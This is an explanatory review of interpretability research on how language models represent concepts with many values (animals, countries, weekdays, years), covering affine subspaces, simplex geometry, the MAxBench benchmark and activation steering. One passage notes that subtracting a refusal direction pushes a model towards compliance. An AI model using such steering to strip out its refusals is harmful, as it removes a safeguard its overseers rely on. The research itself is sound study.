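# Recovering and steering concepts with many values in language models: geometries, methods and evaluation

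## Concepts with many values and what it means to recover one

Interpretability researchers study what the numbers computed inside a language model represent. Much of their work has dealt with concepts that are either present or absent, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to refuse a request. But many everyday concepts, such as animals, countries and days of the week, have more than two values. These concepts are called multinomial. Each value, such as owl or Japan, is called an instance, and instances often fall into categories, as owls and ducks are both birds.

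Recovering a multinomial concept means finding the part of the model's internal space that represents it, ideally all of that part and nothing else. One way to check a recovery is to steer the model into that part of the space and read what it writes. Such steering is also one reason to attempt recovery.

### Activations and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of d numbers, where d is usually a thousand or more. The vector then passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

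Here, an activation is the vector in the residual stream at one token and one layer, which can be pictured as a point in d-dimensional space. If the model is going to continue the unfinished sentence "The bird that hoots and hunts at night is called an" with "owl", the activation at the last token must carry information about owls at some layer. A few hundred unfinished sentences about different animals give a few hundred points, and the question is what shape they form.

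Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output, without changing its weights or the prompt. In the simplest version, the experimenter adds the same vector to the activation at one chosen layer at each step, and every later layer computes from the altered activation.

### Concepts as directions

Most steering is based on the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, gives its usual form, which is that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. A direction is a single line through the origin, and how far an activation lies along that line gives the degree to which the concept applies.

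Some of the evidence for the hypothesis is older than today's models. The vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", an example that *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses to explain the hypothesis. The words in each pair differ mainly in gender, so the shared difference is a candidate for the gender direction. The same paper cites linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. Such a probe can estimate whether a model's output will be in French, and its weights also form a direction. To investigate why training might produce linear representations, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They showed that the training objective and the built-in bias of gradient descent (the procedure that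 adjusts the model's weights) together favour linear representations, and they confirmed some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2.

People often invoke the hypothesis loosely, and it matters which version they mean. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers one formal version, in which each concept Cᵢ has a vector cᵢ and the activation is their sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

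This formula only requires the pieces to add together, so a concept such as ANIMALS need not be one line. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. For example, if adding the same vector to every activation counts as no change, then the origin has no special meaning. It then makes no sense to ask whether a concept's shape passes through the origin, but that question is worth asking for multinomial concepts.

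One direction can be enough for a yes-or-no concept, because the two ways along a line can represent its two states. The standard example is refusal, which Arditi and colleagues described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). An experimenter can measure one number along that direction to see which state the model is in, add the vector to push the model towards refusal, or subtract it to push the model towards compliance.

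### What a single direction leaves open

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) write in their workshop slides for *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that "a linear direction can only encode a binary concept". Part of the difficulty is that finding a direction by subtraction requires a natural contrast, such as male and female, and "is an animal" has no obvious opposite to subtract. They therefore give "is an animal" its own vector, with a length as well as a direction, and build concepts with many values out of several such vectors.

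A line also has an order. Put lion, owl and frog on one and some animal has to sit between the other two, so that anyone who moves the activation from lion to frog must pass the owl on the way. Nothing about animals calls for this. (For years the order would be right, though the line might still have to bend.)

Researchers have also raised more practical objections to using a single direction. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe that the vector found for a concept varies with the data and the classifier's training, so they approximate a subspace of vectors instead. Aaron Mueller reports, in the abstract of a talk in the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute*, that single directions are insufficient even for simple concepts when several are tested together. This claim is stronger than the one about animals, since it would count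 against directions even for the concepts they should suit best. Still, a single direction often works for refusal and similar cases.

Once a single line has been ruled out, recovering ANIMALS requires determining what shape to look for, how many dimensions it has, and where it lies in activation space. None of these is known in advance, and the answers may differ between ANIMALS and DAYS.

Divya Appapogu, Freya Behrens, Yonatan Belinkov and Aaron Mueller published the benchmark *MAxBench* in September 2026 to compare different ways of representing a concept on equal terms. They wanted to know how to measure the quality of a concept representation whatever its geometry, how to steer with it, and which methods of finding it do well and why. They compared 10 methods, which between them assume five types of geometry: a direction, a collection of directions, an affine subspace, a mixture of Gaussian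 clouds and a non-linear manifold. They tested six concepts (ANIMALS, COUNTRIES, VEHICLES, PLANTS, DAYS and YEARS) on four models (Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B). An abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, describes a similar but narrower project that considers only affine subspaces.

### Lines, flat spaces and curves

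All the flat shapes come from one formula. Appapogu and colleagues define an affine subspace as the set of points

Lq + b

where L is a matrix with k columns, each a vector of length one at right angles to the others, q is any list of k numbers, and b is a fixed vector. The columns of L form the basis, and they give the directions in which one can move. The number k is the rank, or dimension. The vector b is the offset: start at b, then move along the columns of L by the amounts in q.

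If b is zero, the affine subspace passes through the origin and is called a linear subspace. If k is also 1, it is a direction. Because directions are a special case of affine subspaces, a benchmark can apply the same procedure to both.

Any point on the plane would serve equally well as the offset b, because an infinite flat plane has no centre. The choice matters when someone steers with points drawn from the plane, because the draws scatter around b. If b lies far from every animal the model represents, most of the draws will be useless even if the plane is correct. Appapogu and colleagues set b to the centroid, the mean of the activations they collected for the concept.

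A manifold is a smooth shape that looks flat from close up. Lines and planes qualify, so Appapogu and colleagues reserve "non-linear manifold" for shapes that are not affine subspaces. A loop through the seven days of the week is an example. A single number, the distance travelled round the loop, fixes a position on it, but no straight line contains the loop. A plane can contain a round loop, but it also contains the middle of the loop, which may not correspond to any day.

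### Three animals in three dimensions

Suppose activations had only three coordinates, x, y and z, and three animals had these mean activations:

- lion: (4, 1, 0)
- owl: (4, −1, 0)
- frog: (4, 0, 1)

Suppose also that activations about other subjects have x close to 0.

All three animals have x = 4, so they lie on the plane x = 4, which is an affine subspace of dimension 2. Its basis can be (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the centroid of the three animals gives the offset b = (4, 0, ⅓). Relative to b, the frog has coordinates (0, ⅔) in this basis, and the owl has coordinates (−1, −⅓).

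Without the offset, the plane moves to the origin and becomes x = 0. It contains none of the animals, each of which is 4 units away. On the assumption above, everything that is not an animal lies near this plane.

No two-dimensional plane through the origin holds all three points, because none of the three vectors is a combination of the other two (their determinant is −8, not 0). A linear subspace therefore needs three dimensions to hold them, which here is the whole space. In a real model d is much larger, so three dimensions would still be a small part of the space. Doing without the offset b never takes more than one extra dimension, because adding b to the basis is always enough. But the larger subspace also contains the origin and (−4, −1, 0), the negative of the lion vector. Most points drawn around the origin would have nothing to do with animals.

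What about a single direction? The line along (1, 0, 0) does one job perfectly. Read the position of an activation along it, and animals score 4 while everything else scores about 0. For telling one animal from another it is worthless, because lion, owl and frog all score the same. Subtract the owl from the lion, on the other hand, and the answer is (0, 2, 0), which separates those two and has lost the 4 that made them both animals. Differences between instances always cancel what the instances share. They can supply a basis, and the offset has to come from somewhere else. (It matters a good deal in MAxBench's measured results.)

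The example also fits the formula in which an activation is a sum of concept vectors. The lion is (4, 0, 0), the part for being an animal, plus (0, 1, 0), the part for being a lion. If every instance of a concept adds its own small vector to a common one, the instances should lie in an affine subspace. The affine picture is therefore compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, at least in its additive version. It also predates MAxBench, since *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) formally defined concepts as affine subspaces and cited the evidence for linear encoding as the motivation.

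In a real model, the same lion gives a different point in every sentence, and the model represents far more than three animals, whose points may not lie exactly on any plane. The plane also contains activations that no text would produce, such as (4, 900, 0). A method that steers with a plane therefore has to stay near the cloud of points that the plane summarises.

### Steering to some animal, or to an owl

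Steering a multinomial concept can mean making the model bring in the concept in general, so that it mentions some animal, or making it bring in a chosen value, so that it mentions an owl and no other animal.

In the toy example, the first aim requires steering to any point on the plane x = 4 that is not too far from the animals. If the output should vary between attempts, the point should vary too, because steering to the centroid every time may produce the same animal every time. The second aim requires steering to the particular point (4, −1, 0), so one must know both the plane and the owl's position on it.

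Earlier methods combine the two to different degrees. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels and colleagues steered to a chosen value on a circle of weekdays. According to Appapogu and colleagues, they replaced the angle for Monday with the angle for another day and rebuilt the activation. Shafran and colleagues, in *From Directions to Regions* (2026), can do either. They describe activation space as many local clouds, move an activation towards the centre of a cloud to bring in the general concept, and then shift it within the cloud to adjust the finer meaning.

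MAxBench tests the first aim. It steers with many points drawn from a recovered geometry and checks whether animals appear and whether they vary. A method can succeed at this and still fail at the second aim. A loose cloud around the right centroid might produce a varied mix of animals without showing where the owl is. The reverse can also happen. A list of mean activations, one per animal, could in principle steer to any animal on the list without containing a general representation of ANIMALS, and it could not steer to a giraffe if nobody had collected giraffe sentences.

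### Exclusivity and completeness

Appapogu and colleagues judge a recovered concept by whether its representation is exclusive, meaning it holds only the target concept, and complete, meaning it covers the whole concept. Exclusivity corresponds to a search engine's precision, the share of results that are relevant, and completeness to its recall, the share of relevant pages that are returned. A representation can be complete without being exclusive, just as a search that returns every page on the web has perfect recall but very low precision.

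The toy animals show how the two come apart, on the assumption that activations near x = 4 are always about animals and others never are:

| Candidate for ANIMALS | Exclusive? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| The single point (4, 1, 0) | Yes | No, lions only |
| The line through lion and owl | Yes | No, misses the frog |
| The plane x = 4 | Yes, near the animals | Yes |
| The plane x = 0 | No | No |
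| The whole space | No | Yes |

A method given only lions and owls would find the line in the second row. No real dataset includes every animal either, so Appapogu and colleagues ask that a recovered geometry also contain instances that were not used to find it. They hold out some instances, or a whole category, and fit the geometry to the rest.

The two ideas have a strict reading and a practical one. On the strict reading, all the information needed to recognise or generate text about the concept should be recoverable from the representation, information about other things should not be, and directions orthogonal to the representation should contain nothing else specific to the concept. On the practical reading, if the concept is animals, points drawn from the representation should make the model write about many kinds of animal. MAxBench scores the practical reading, using a judge model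 to rate the text and an entropy formula to measure its variety. A representation might pass that test and fail the strict one, for instance if the model kept a second copy of the same information elsewhere in its activations.

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) uses slightly different criteria. "Containment" means that a subspace represents a concept fully and the space outside it does not, so it combines completeness with a check for second copies. "Disentanglement" means that the subspace is isolated from other concepts, which is close to exclusivity.

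Exclusivity is hard to establish from activations alone. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) found that individual features inside a model typically responded to only one concept each, but that steering with a single feature often affected many concepts. This is a good reason to judge a recovered concept by what the model writes under steering.

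## How unordered categories such as animals and countries are laid out

The best-developed proposal for concepts without a natural order, such as animals and countries, is that each value sits at a corner of a flat-sided solid, and that this solid is at right angles to the vector for the concept as a whole. Park and colleagues derived this shape mathematically and then looked for it in two language models, but only at the models' output. Experimenters usually steer in the middle layers, where the evidence is thinner and somewhat different.

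### A vector for "is an animal"

A language model stores a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, which researchers call the token's output embedding (or unembedding). To choose the next token y, the model takes the dot product of the last layer's activation, ℓ, with every output embedding g(y) and turns the results into probabilities:

P(y) ∝ exp(ℓ · g(y))

The log odds of "dog" against "cat" therefore equal ℓ · (g(dog) − g(cat)). Adding a vector v to the activation changes these log odds by v · (g(dog) − g(cat)), whatever text came before.

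Park and colleagues combine this fact with a strict requirement. Adding the vector for "is an animal" must make animal words more likely without changing other concepts, including those that vary independently of animals, such as whether the text is in French or English. It must also preserve distinctions among animals, because a vector that favoured dogs over cats would be partly a vector for dogs.

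For "dog" and "cat", the requirement means that the change in their log odds must be zero, so both words have the same dot product with v. The same goes for any two animal words, and for any two words that are not animals. If v has length one, every animal word therefore sits at one position along v, and every other word sits at a lower one. Moving the origin to the lower position puts the animal words at b, the gap between the two groups. Park and colleagues give the animal vector the length b.

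Lengths and angles depend on the coordinates, so the output embeddings are first "whitened", which means the space is stretched and squeezed until the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in every direction. The model's probabilities stay the same if the activations are changed to match. But whitening changes which vectors are perpendicular, and the main objection to the results is based on this change.

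### Corners and right angles

Mammal, bird and fish are values of one concept, and each gets a vector in the same way. Park and colleagues then represent the concept as a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are these three vectors.

They also show that if the model can produce any mix of probabilities over a concept's k values, the polytope is a simplex, a shape with k corners in k − 1 dimensions. For example, if the model can produce any mix over mammal, bird and fish, some change to the activation must make fish more likely without altering the odds of mammal against bird. If the three corners lay on one line, no movement along that line could do this. If they form a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side works. By the same argument, four values form a tetrahedron.

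The result about hierarchies concerns the vector for mammal minus the vector for animal. This difference separates mammals from the other animals and has no effect on words outside the category. It therefore represents a distinction among animals, which the animal vector must leave alone. Park and colleagues chose their coordinates so that vectors which do not interfere in this way are perpendicular, which gives

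ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

Every kind of animal then has the same position along the animal vector, and the differences between kinds are at right angles to it. The toy lion, owl and frog had the same structure. The theory therefore describes an affine subspace, with the differences as its basis and the animal vector as a possible offset. It predicts that adding the animal vector makes animals more likely without favouring any of them, and that adding the bird vector minus the mammal vector replaces mammals with birds.

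### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested the theory with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. They estimated a vector for each of 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from the output embeddings of Gemma-2B, then repeated the noun test on LLaMA-3-8B. They used linear discriminant analysis, which gives less weight to directions in which a concept's own words vary widely. Taking the plain mean of the words' embeddings gave noisier results.

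They estimated each vector from 70% of a concept's words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for all other words. The held-out members came out close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the embeddings among the words, the held-out members dropped to about 0. A real concept's vector therefore generalises to words not used to estimate it, which is close to what completeness requires.

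Next they computed what happens to the log odds when one adds the vector for a broad contrast, such as plant to animal.

| Vector added | Change for word pairs across that contrast | Finer contrast | Change for word pairs across the finer contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

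A change of 5.13 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about 170, while the finer contrasts hardly move on average. But the spread of about 1.2 means that the odds between a particular mammal word and a particular reptile word could easily shift by a factor of three in either direction. So the vector favors neither mammals nor reptiles as a group, but it can favor individual words. The test also involved no generated text. At the last layer, an added vector has the same effect on the log odds in every context, and anyone can calculate that effect from the output embeddings alone.

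Across the hierarchy, a parent's vector was also nearly perpendicular to the child-minus-parent difference, with a cosine close to 0. The cosine was far from 0 when Park and colleagues chose the parent at random, or when they used the true parent but skipped the whitening.

### The same shapes from nonsense

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts*. It reports running the original paper's code on made-up categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated objects. These categories also formed simplices and showed right angles, as did animal categories in random, untrained output embeddings.

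The post attributes this to whitening and high dimension. Whitening pushes the token vectors towards being perpendicular to one another, and can make them exactly perpendicular if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. For example, suppose six tokens, a to f, have perpendicular vectors of length one. If a, b and c are called "bleggs" and a alone is called a "lant", the blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with lant minus blegg is ⅓ − ⅓ = 0, as the theorem requires, even though the categories are meaningless. (The post writes the blegg vector as a sum, which would give −2, but the identity needs the average, which has the length Park and colleagues prescribe.) Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines that typically differ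 from 0 by about 0.02.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a shorter version of the post, also plotted joy and sadness as perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Kiho Park replied in the comments that the plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, the cosine between them was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68. He agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines and pointed to new ones.

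One of these baselines partly supports the critics. With shuffled embeddings, the right angles remained as long as the child concept's words were a subset of the parent's, so overlap between the word lists is enough to produce them. To remove the overlap, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept. The real embeddings kept their right angles, but the cosines for the shuffled ones moved to around −0.2.

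After this exchange, the simplex should count for little as evidence, because three points almost always form a triangle, whatever they stand for. The held-out words and the separate 70% samples are better evidence, because shuffled embeddings fail both tests. The critics still doubted that one could steer both ways along a vector if the opposite of sadness is not joy. That matters for emotions but much less for ANIMALS, which has no opposite to steer towards.

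### How many dimensions K values need

The simplex does give a useful count of dimensions, because any K distinct points fit in a flat space of at most K − 1 dimensions. Subtracting one value's point from each of the others gives K − 1 difference vectors, and moving along these from that point reaches all the other values. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), no smaller flat space holds them all, so ten countries would need nine dimensions.

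*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) splits activation space into a part for the concept and a part perpendicular to it. It also gives the concept's part one dimension fewer than the concept has values. This subspace is linear and has no offset, because it only has to tell the values apart. Steering towards animals from a sentence about something else would need the offset as well.

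Guerner and colleagues tested their idea on English verbs and found a single dimension that held much of the information about whether a verb was singular or plural. By changing it, they could control which form two language models produced. This dimension doesn't cover their third label, for words without number. The same approach failed to control grammatical gender in French, which shows that a subspace can have the right number of dimensions and still not work for steering.

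Guerner and colleagues also point out a problem with the strict reading of completeness, which requires that nothing outside the representation carry information about the concept. If a text uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, then knowing which verb is coming reveals the number, so erasing all information about number would also erase the distinction between the verbs. Owls and night-time are similarly correlated. They therefore measure information after breaking such correlations, by pairing the concept part of one activation with the remainder of another.

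### Word co-occurrence as an explanation

Park and colleagues explain the hierarchical layout of output embeddings by what a concept vector must do. Nava and Wyart (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear near one another in text, and this alone can produce the layout.

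A small example shows how. Take lion, wolf, owl and duck, and give each pair a score for how often the two words appear together, after correcting for how common each word is. Let the score be 0.5 within mammals or within birds, 0.2 between a mammal and a bird, and 1 for a word with itself. Now find four vectors whose dot products equal these scores. Their main axes, in order of strength (the sum of squared positions along the axis), are:

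| Axis | Strength |
|---|---|
| All four animals on the same side | 1.9 |
| Lion and wolf against owl and duck | 1.1 |
| Lion against wolf | 0.5 |
| Owl against duck | 0.5 |

The strongest axis represents what all the animals share. The next separates the two categories, and the weakest separate individuals within a category. Removing the shared axis leaves three axes, which is K − 1 for K = 4 animals.

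Nava and Wyart prove a general version for binary trees, assuming that the score is positive, depends only on the distance between two words in the tree, and falls as that distance grows. The proof uses the tree's symmetry. Because swapping the two branches below any node leaves all the distances unchanged, each axis either does not separate those branches or puts them on opposite sides. Splits higher in the tree have stronger axes. In real text, the average score fell roughly exponentially with distance.

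They then sampled WordNet trees with three levels below the root, up to 5,000 for each root word. They compared the predicted axes with those of Gemma 2B's output embeddings and of word2vec, an older method that builds one vector per word from co-occurrence. Both matched the prediction much better than shuffled labels did. The co-occurrence model also reproduced the near-right angles between parent vectors and child-minus-parent differences, but not exactly, even without noise.

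Nava and Wyart conclude that the layout may be useful for the model's function but is not driven by it. The first claim is safe, but the second is less certain. Their theoretical model shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but training could also favour it for other reasons. They acknowledge that the theory applies directly only to embeddings like word2vec's, and they left ambiguous words out of the analysis.

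Whichever explanation is right, a low-dimensional subspace fitted by keeping the strongest axes will keep the broad splits and lose the fine ones. In the example, a one-dimensional fit around the centroid separates mammals from birds but not a lion from a wolf. If middle layers share this order, sampling points from a low-rank subspace should vary the category of animal more readily than the particular animal within a category.

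### Evidence from the middle layers

Park and colleagues say that their whitening works only for the final layer and that the geometry of the internal layers is an open question. The effect of adding a vector at an internal layer is also harder to calculate, because every later layer transforms what was added.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied languages, another concept with many unordered values, in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, an early study of the inner layers. They used XLM-R, a model that predicts missing words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they collected about 262,000 activations at every layer and fitted an affine subspace through the mean, spanned by the directions of greatest variation. The median subspace had 335 of the 768 available dimensions.

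To test whether these subspaces held the information needed to predict text, they projected a language's activations onto its own subspace and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Perplexity rose only slightly with the language's own subspace but a great deal with another language's. Shifting that other subspace to the first language's mean removed most of the increase in the middle layers. In those layers, the languages' subspaces had nearly the same basis and differed mainly in their means.

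Steering results were consistent with this. Chang and colleagues moved activations by the difference between two languages' mean activations and projected them onto the target language's subspace. The share of predicted tokens from the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the original language's share fell from 75% to 21%.

These results change how one should read the K − 1 count. The means of 88 languages fit in 87 dimensions, but each language is a broad cloud that needs hundreds more. A simplex can describe where the centres are and still say nothing about the width of the clouds around them. (Languages are an extreme case, since any sentence at all can be in Spanish, and owls should vary less.)

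*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies categories closer to ANIMALS and COUNTRIES. It covers hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models, using only facts that the model had already learned. For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", the paper approximates the model's computation with a linear map from the activation for Osaka to the activation for Japan. Running the map backwards from a parent gives a direction for its children, even if the parent was missing from the data used to fit the map. For locations, the paper fits the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tests them on Asia and Africa.

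They scored the directions in two ways. Accuracy is how often the direction with the largest dot product belongs to the correct parent. Causality is how often an edit changes the prediction as intended, for instance by subtracting the direction for France from the activations for "Paris" and adding the one for Germany. The edit succeeds if Germany becomes more probable than France. For comparison, they also used the plain average of the children's activations as the direction. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

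| Domain | Accuracy, linear map | Accuracy, average | Causality, linear map | Causality, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The linear map performed best in every domain, and in most of them the average was nearly useless for changing predictions. The test involved swapping one parent for another in a fixed prompt, which is a different task from bringing an animal into open-ended text, so the result does not show that averages are bad for steering in general.

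The gap between accuracy and causality matters more here. A direction that can be used to read off a category cannot always be used to change it. On organisms that all four models knew, Qwen3 14B reached an accuracy of 0.80 but a causality of only 0.12, whereas the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.90 and 0.65.

Sakata and colleagues also found that each domain's hierarchy took up roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,000 to 5,000. Different domains used different subspaces, but their hierarchies had similar structures. Steering within the subspace for organisms should therefore disturb locations relatively little, which is encouraging for exclusivity. These results do not confirm the simplex or the exact right angles of the output embeddings, because the method was not designed to measure them.

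### How context moves a concept

Activations in the middle layers vary with the sentence, unlike output embeddings. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured this variation in 23 models from six families. They put each of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept: owl.") and in five others that brought out, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They then recorded how the word's activation shifted from the neutral one.

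The best single line accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in these shifts, whereas it would account for nearly all of it if context added the same vector to every word. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones, although the correlations were modest (−0.22 to −0.32 and −0.21 to −0.41, respectively, in the four models with reported correlations). The result for concrete words is mildly encouraging for ANIMALS and VEHICLES, whose instances are mostly concrete.

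Hu and colleagues also found that the pattern carried over between models. They predicted a word's shift in one model by averaging the shifts of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that had shifted similarly to it in a different model, and these predictions beat the baseline. The models share only the relations between words, so a steering vector from one model still cannot be used directly in another. A centroid used for steering also depends on the sentences it was computed from, so an owl centroid from one template may lie some distance from where the model represents owls in a story.

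### Regions instead of corners

Once each value is a cloud of points, it is less obvious that values should be pictured as corners. An older idea from cognitive science, which Peter Gärdenfors developed in his work on conceptual spaces, treats a concept as a convex region, so anything between two birds is also a bird. If each category has a prototype, or typical example, and every point belongs to the category with the nearest prototype, the regions are always convex. The prototype, such as a robin for birds, lies inside its region, and less typical members lie further out.

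Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed a related view in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of the vision model DINOv2. They suggest that the activation for an image patch is a sum of several mixtures, each a weighted average of extreme examples called archetypes. One mixture might lean towards rabbit among animals, another towards brown among colours and a third towards fluffy among textures. The polytope still has corners, but the activations fill the space between them. This view fits with attention, the operation that gathers information from other positions, because attention also takes weighted averages. Language models use attention too, but evidence from a vision model only makes the idea plausible for them.

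The two views predict different results when an experimenter adds a large amount of a concept's vector. Under Park and colleagues' definition, adding more of the animal vector always makes animals more likely. If animals instead occupy a bounded region, adding enough of the vector moves the activation out the other side, so it would be safer to pick a point inside the region and move the activation only that far.

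## How ordered values such as weekdays and years are laid out

Weekdays and years, unlike animals, have a natural order. Weekdays also repeat, with Monday following Sunday, but years do not. If a model gives neighbouring values similar activations, those activations should lie along a path, which is a closed loop for weekdays and an open curve for years. Researchers have found such paths in several models and steered along them, but they disagree about whether points on the path between two values mean anything.

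### Why order suggests a curve

The path can be a straight line only if the distances along it add up. Suppose the activations for 1950 and 1951 are 1 unit apart, and so are those for 1951 and 1952. On a straight line, 1950 and 1952 would be 2 units apart. If they are only 1.7 units apart, the three points form a triangle, and any path through them has to bend. Distances probably do level off as years get further apart, because a text about 1900 has almost as much in common with one about 1990 as with one about 1970.

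Word co-occurrence, which can account for the layout of animal categories, also predicts a loop for weekdays. Give each pair of days a score for how often the two appear together. Let the score be 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.2 for days three apart. Seven vectors whose dot products equal these scores have the following main axes:

| Axes | Strength of each |
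|---|---|
| One that all seven days share | 3.2 |
| Two that place the days once round a circle | 1.25 |
| Two that place them twice round a circle | 0.44 |
| Two that place them three times round a circle | 0.20 |

On the first pair of circular axes, day number j has coordinates proportional to cos(2πj/7) and sin(2πj/7). The two axes are equally strong because moving every day forward by one leaves all the scores unchanged, so no direction across the circle is special. This circle accounts for about two thirds of the variation between days, and four weaker axes account for the rest. The seven points therefore span six dimensions (K − 1 for K = 7), and the flat circle appears only when they are projected onto the plane of the first two axes.

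*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Karkada and colleagues and by Prieto and colleagues as evidence that training text has this kind of pattern and that the pattern shapes the activations. But a concept's order alone does not determine the shape. In the robot-control models of *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), wrist rotation traces an open arc instead of a circle, because the joint cannot turn all the way round.

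### The weekday and month circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles with a search that did not start from weekdays. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training penalises using many vectors at once. Two vectors could span the plane of a circle, but most points on the circle would then need both. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many vectors, each for its own part of the circle, with neighbouring vectors pointing in similar directions.

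Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They then inspected each cloud of rebuilt points with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud varies most. In GPT-2, one group gave the seven weekdays in order round a circle, another gave the months, and a third gave the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had the weekday and month circles. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured something like intensity, which set the circle's radius, so the whole shape resembled a cone. (It is less obvious why the years should curl round, since a century does not repeat.)

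A circle in a plane might still be two unrelated one-dimensional features plotted against each other. To rule this out, they defined a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind, since they are roughly independent. Dog breeds with one direction each are an example of the second, since a dog is usually only one breed. A circle can't be split in either way, because the horizontal position restricts the vertical position to at most two values, however the circle is rotated.

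Real clouds rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured the degree of fit:

- For independence, they turned the plane through many angles and computed the mutual information between the two coordinates, which is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. They kept the lowest value.
- For parts that are never active together, they looked for the narrow straight band that caught the largest share of the points. A band can pass through at most two of a heptagon's seven corners.

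An irreducible cloud scores high on the first measure and low on the second. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekday, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two measures combined. The search found few other interpretable shapes, and Engels and colleagues could not say whether such shapes are rare or their method misses them.

By this definition, a simplex with one corner per animal is reducible. A simplex for K animals spans K − 1 dimensions, but it can be broken down into one-dimensional features. The weekday circle cannot be broken down this way, though Engels and colleagues still call it linear in one sense, because it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

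### Calendar arithmetic

Next they tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions correct, out of 49 | Month questions correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles and cannot do the arithmetic, so finding a circle does not show that the model uses it.

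Engels and colleagues therefore tested how changing a day's position on the circle affected the answers of the two larger models. They took the activation at the token for the starting day, kept its first five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to the day's position on a circle of radius 1. They then replaced, for example, Monday's position with Thursday's, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. This left the two circle coordinates as the only information about the starting day in the activation.

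In the early layers, this worked almost as well as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about Thursday, and usually better than copying all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

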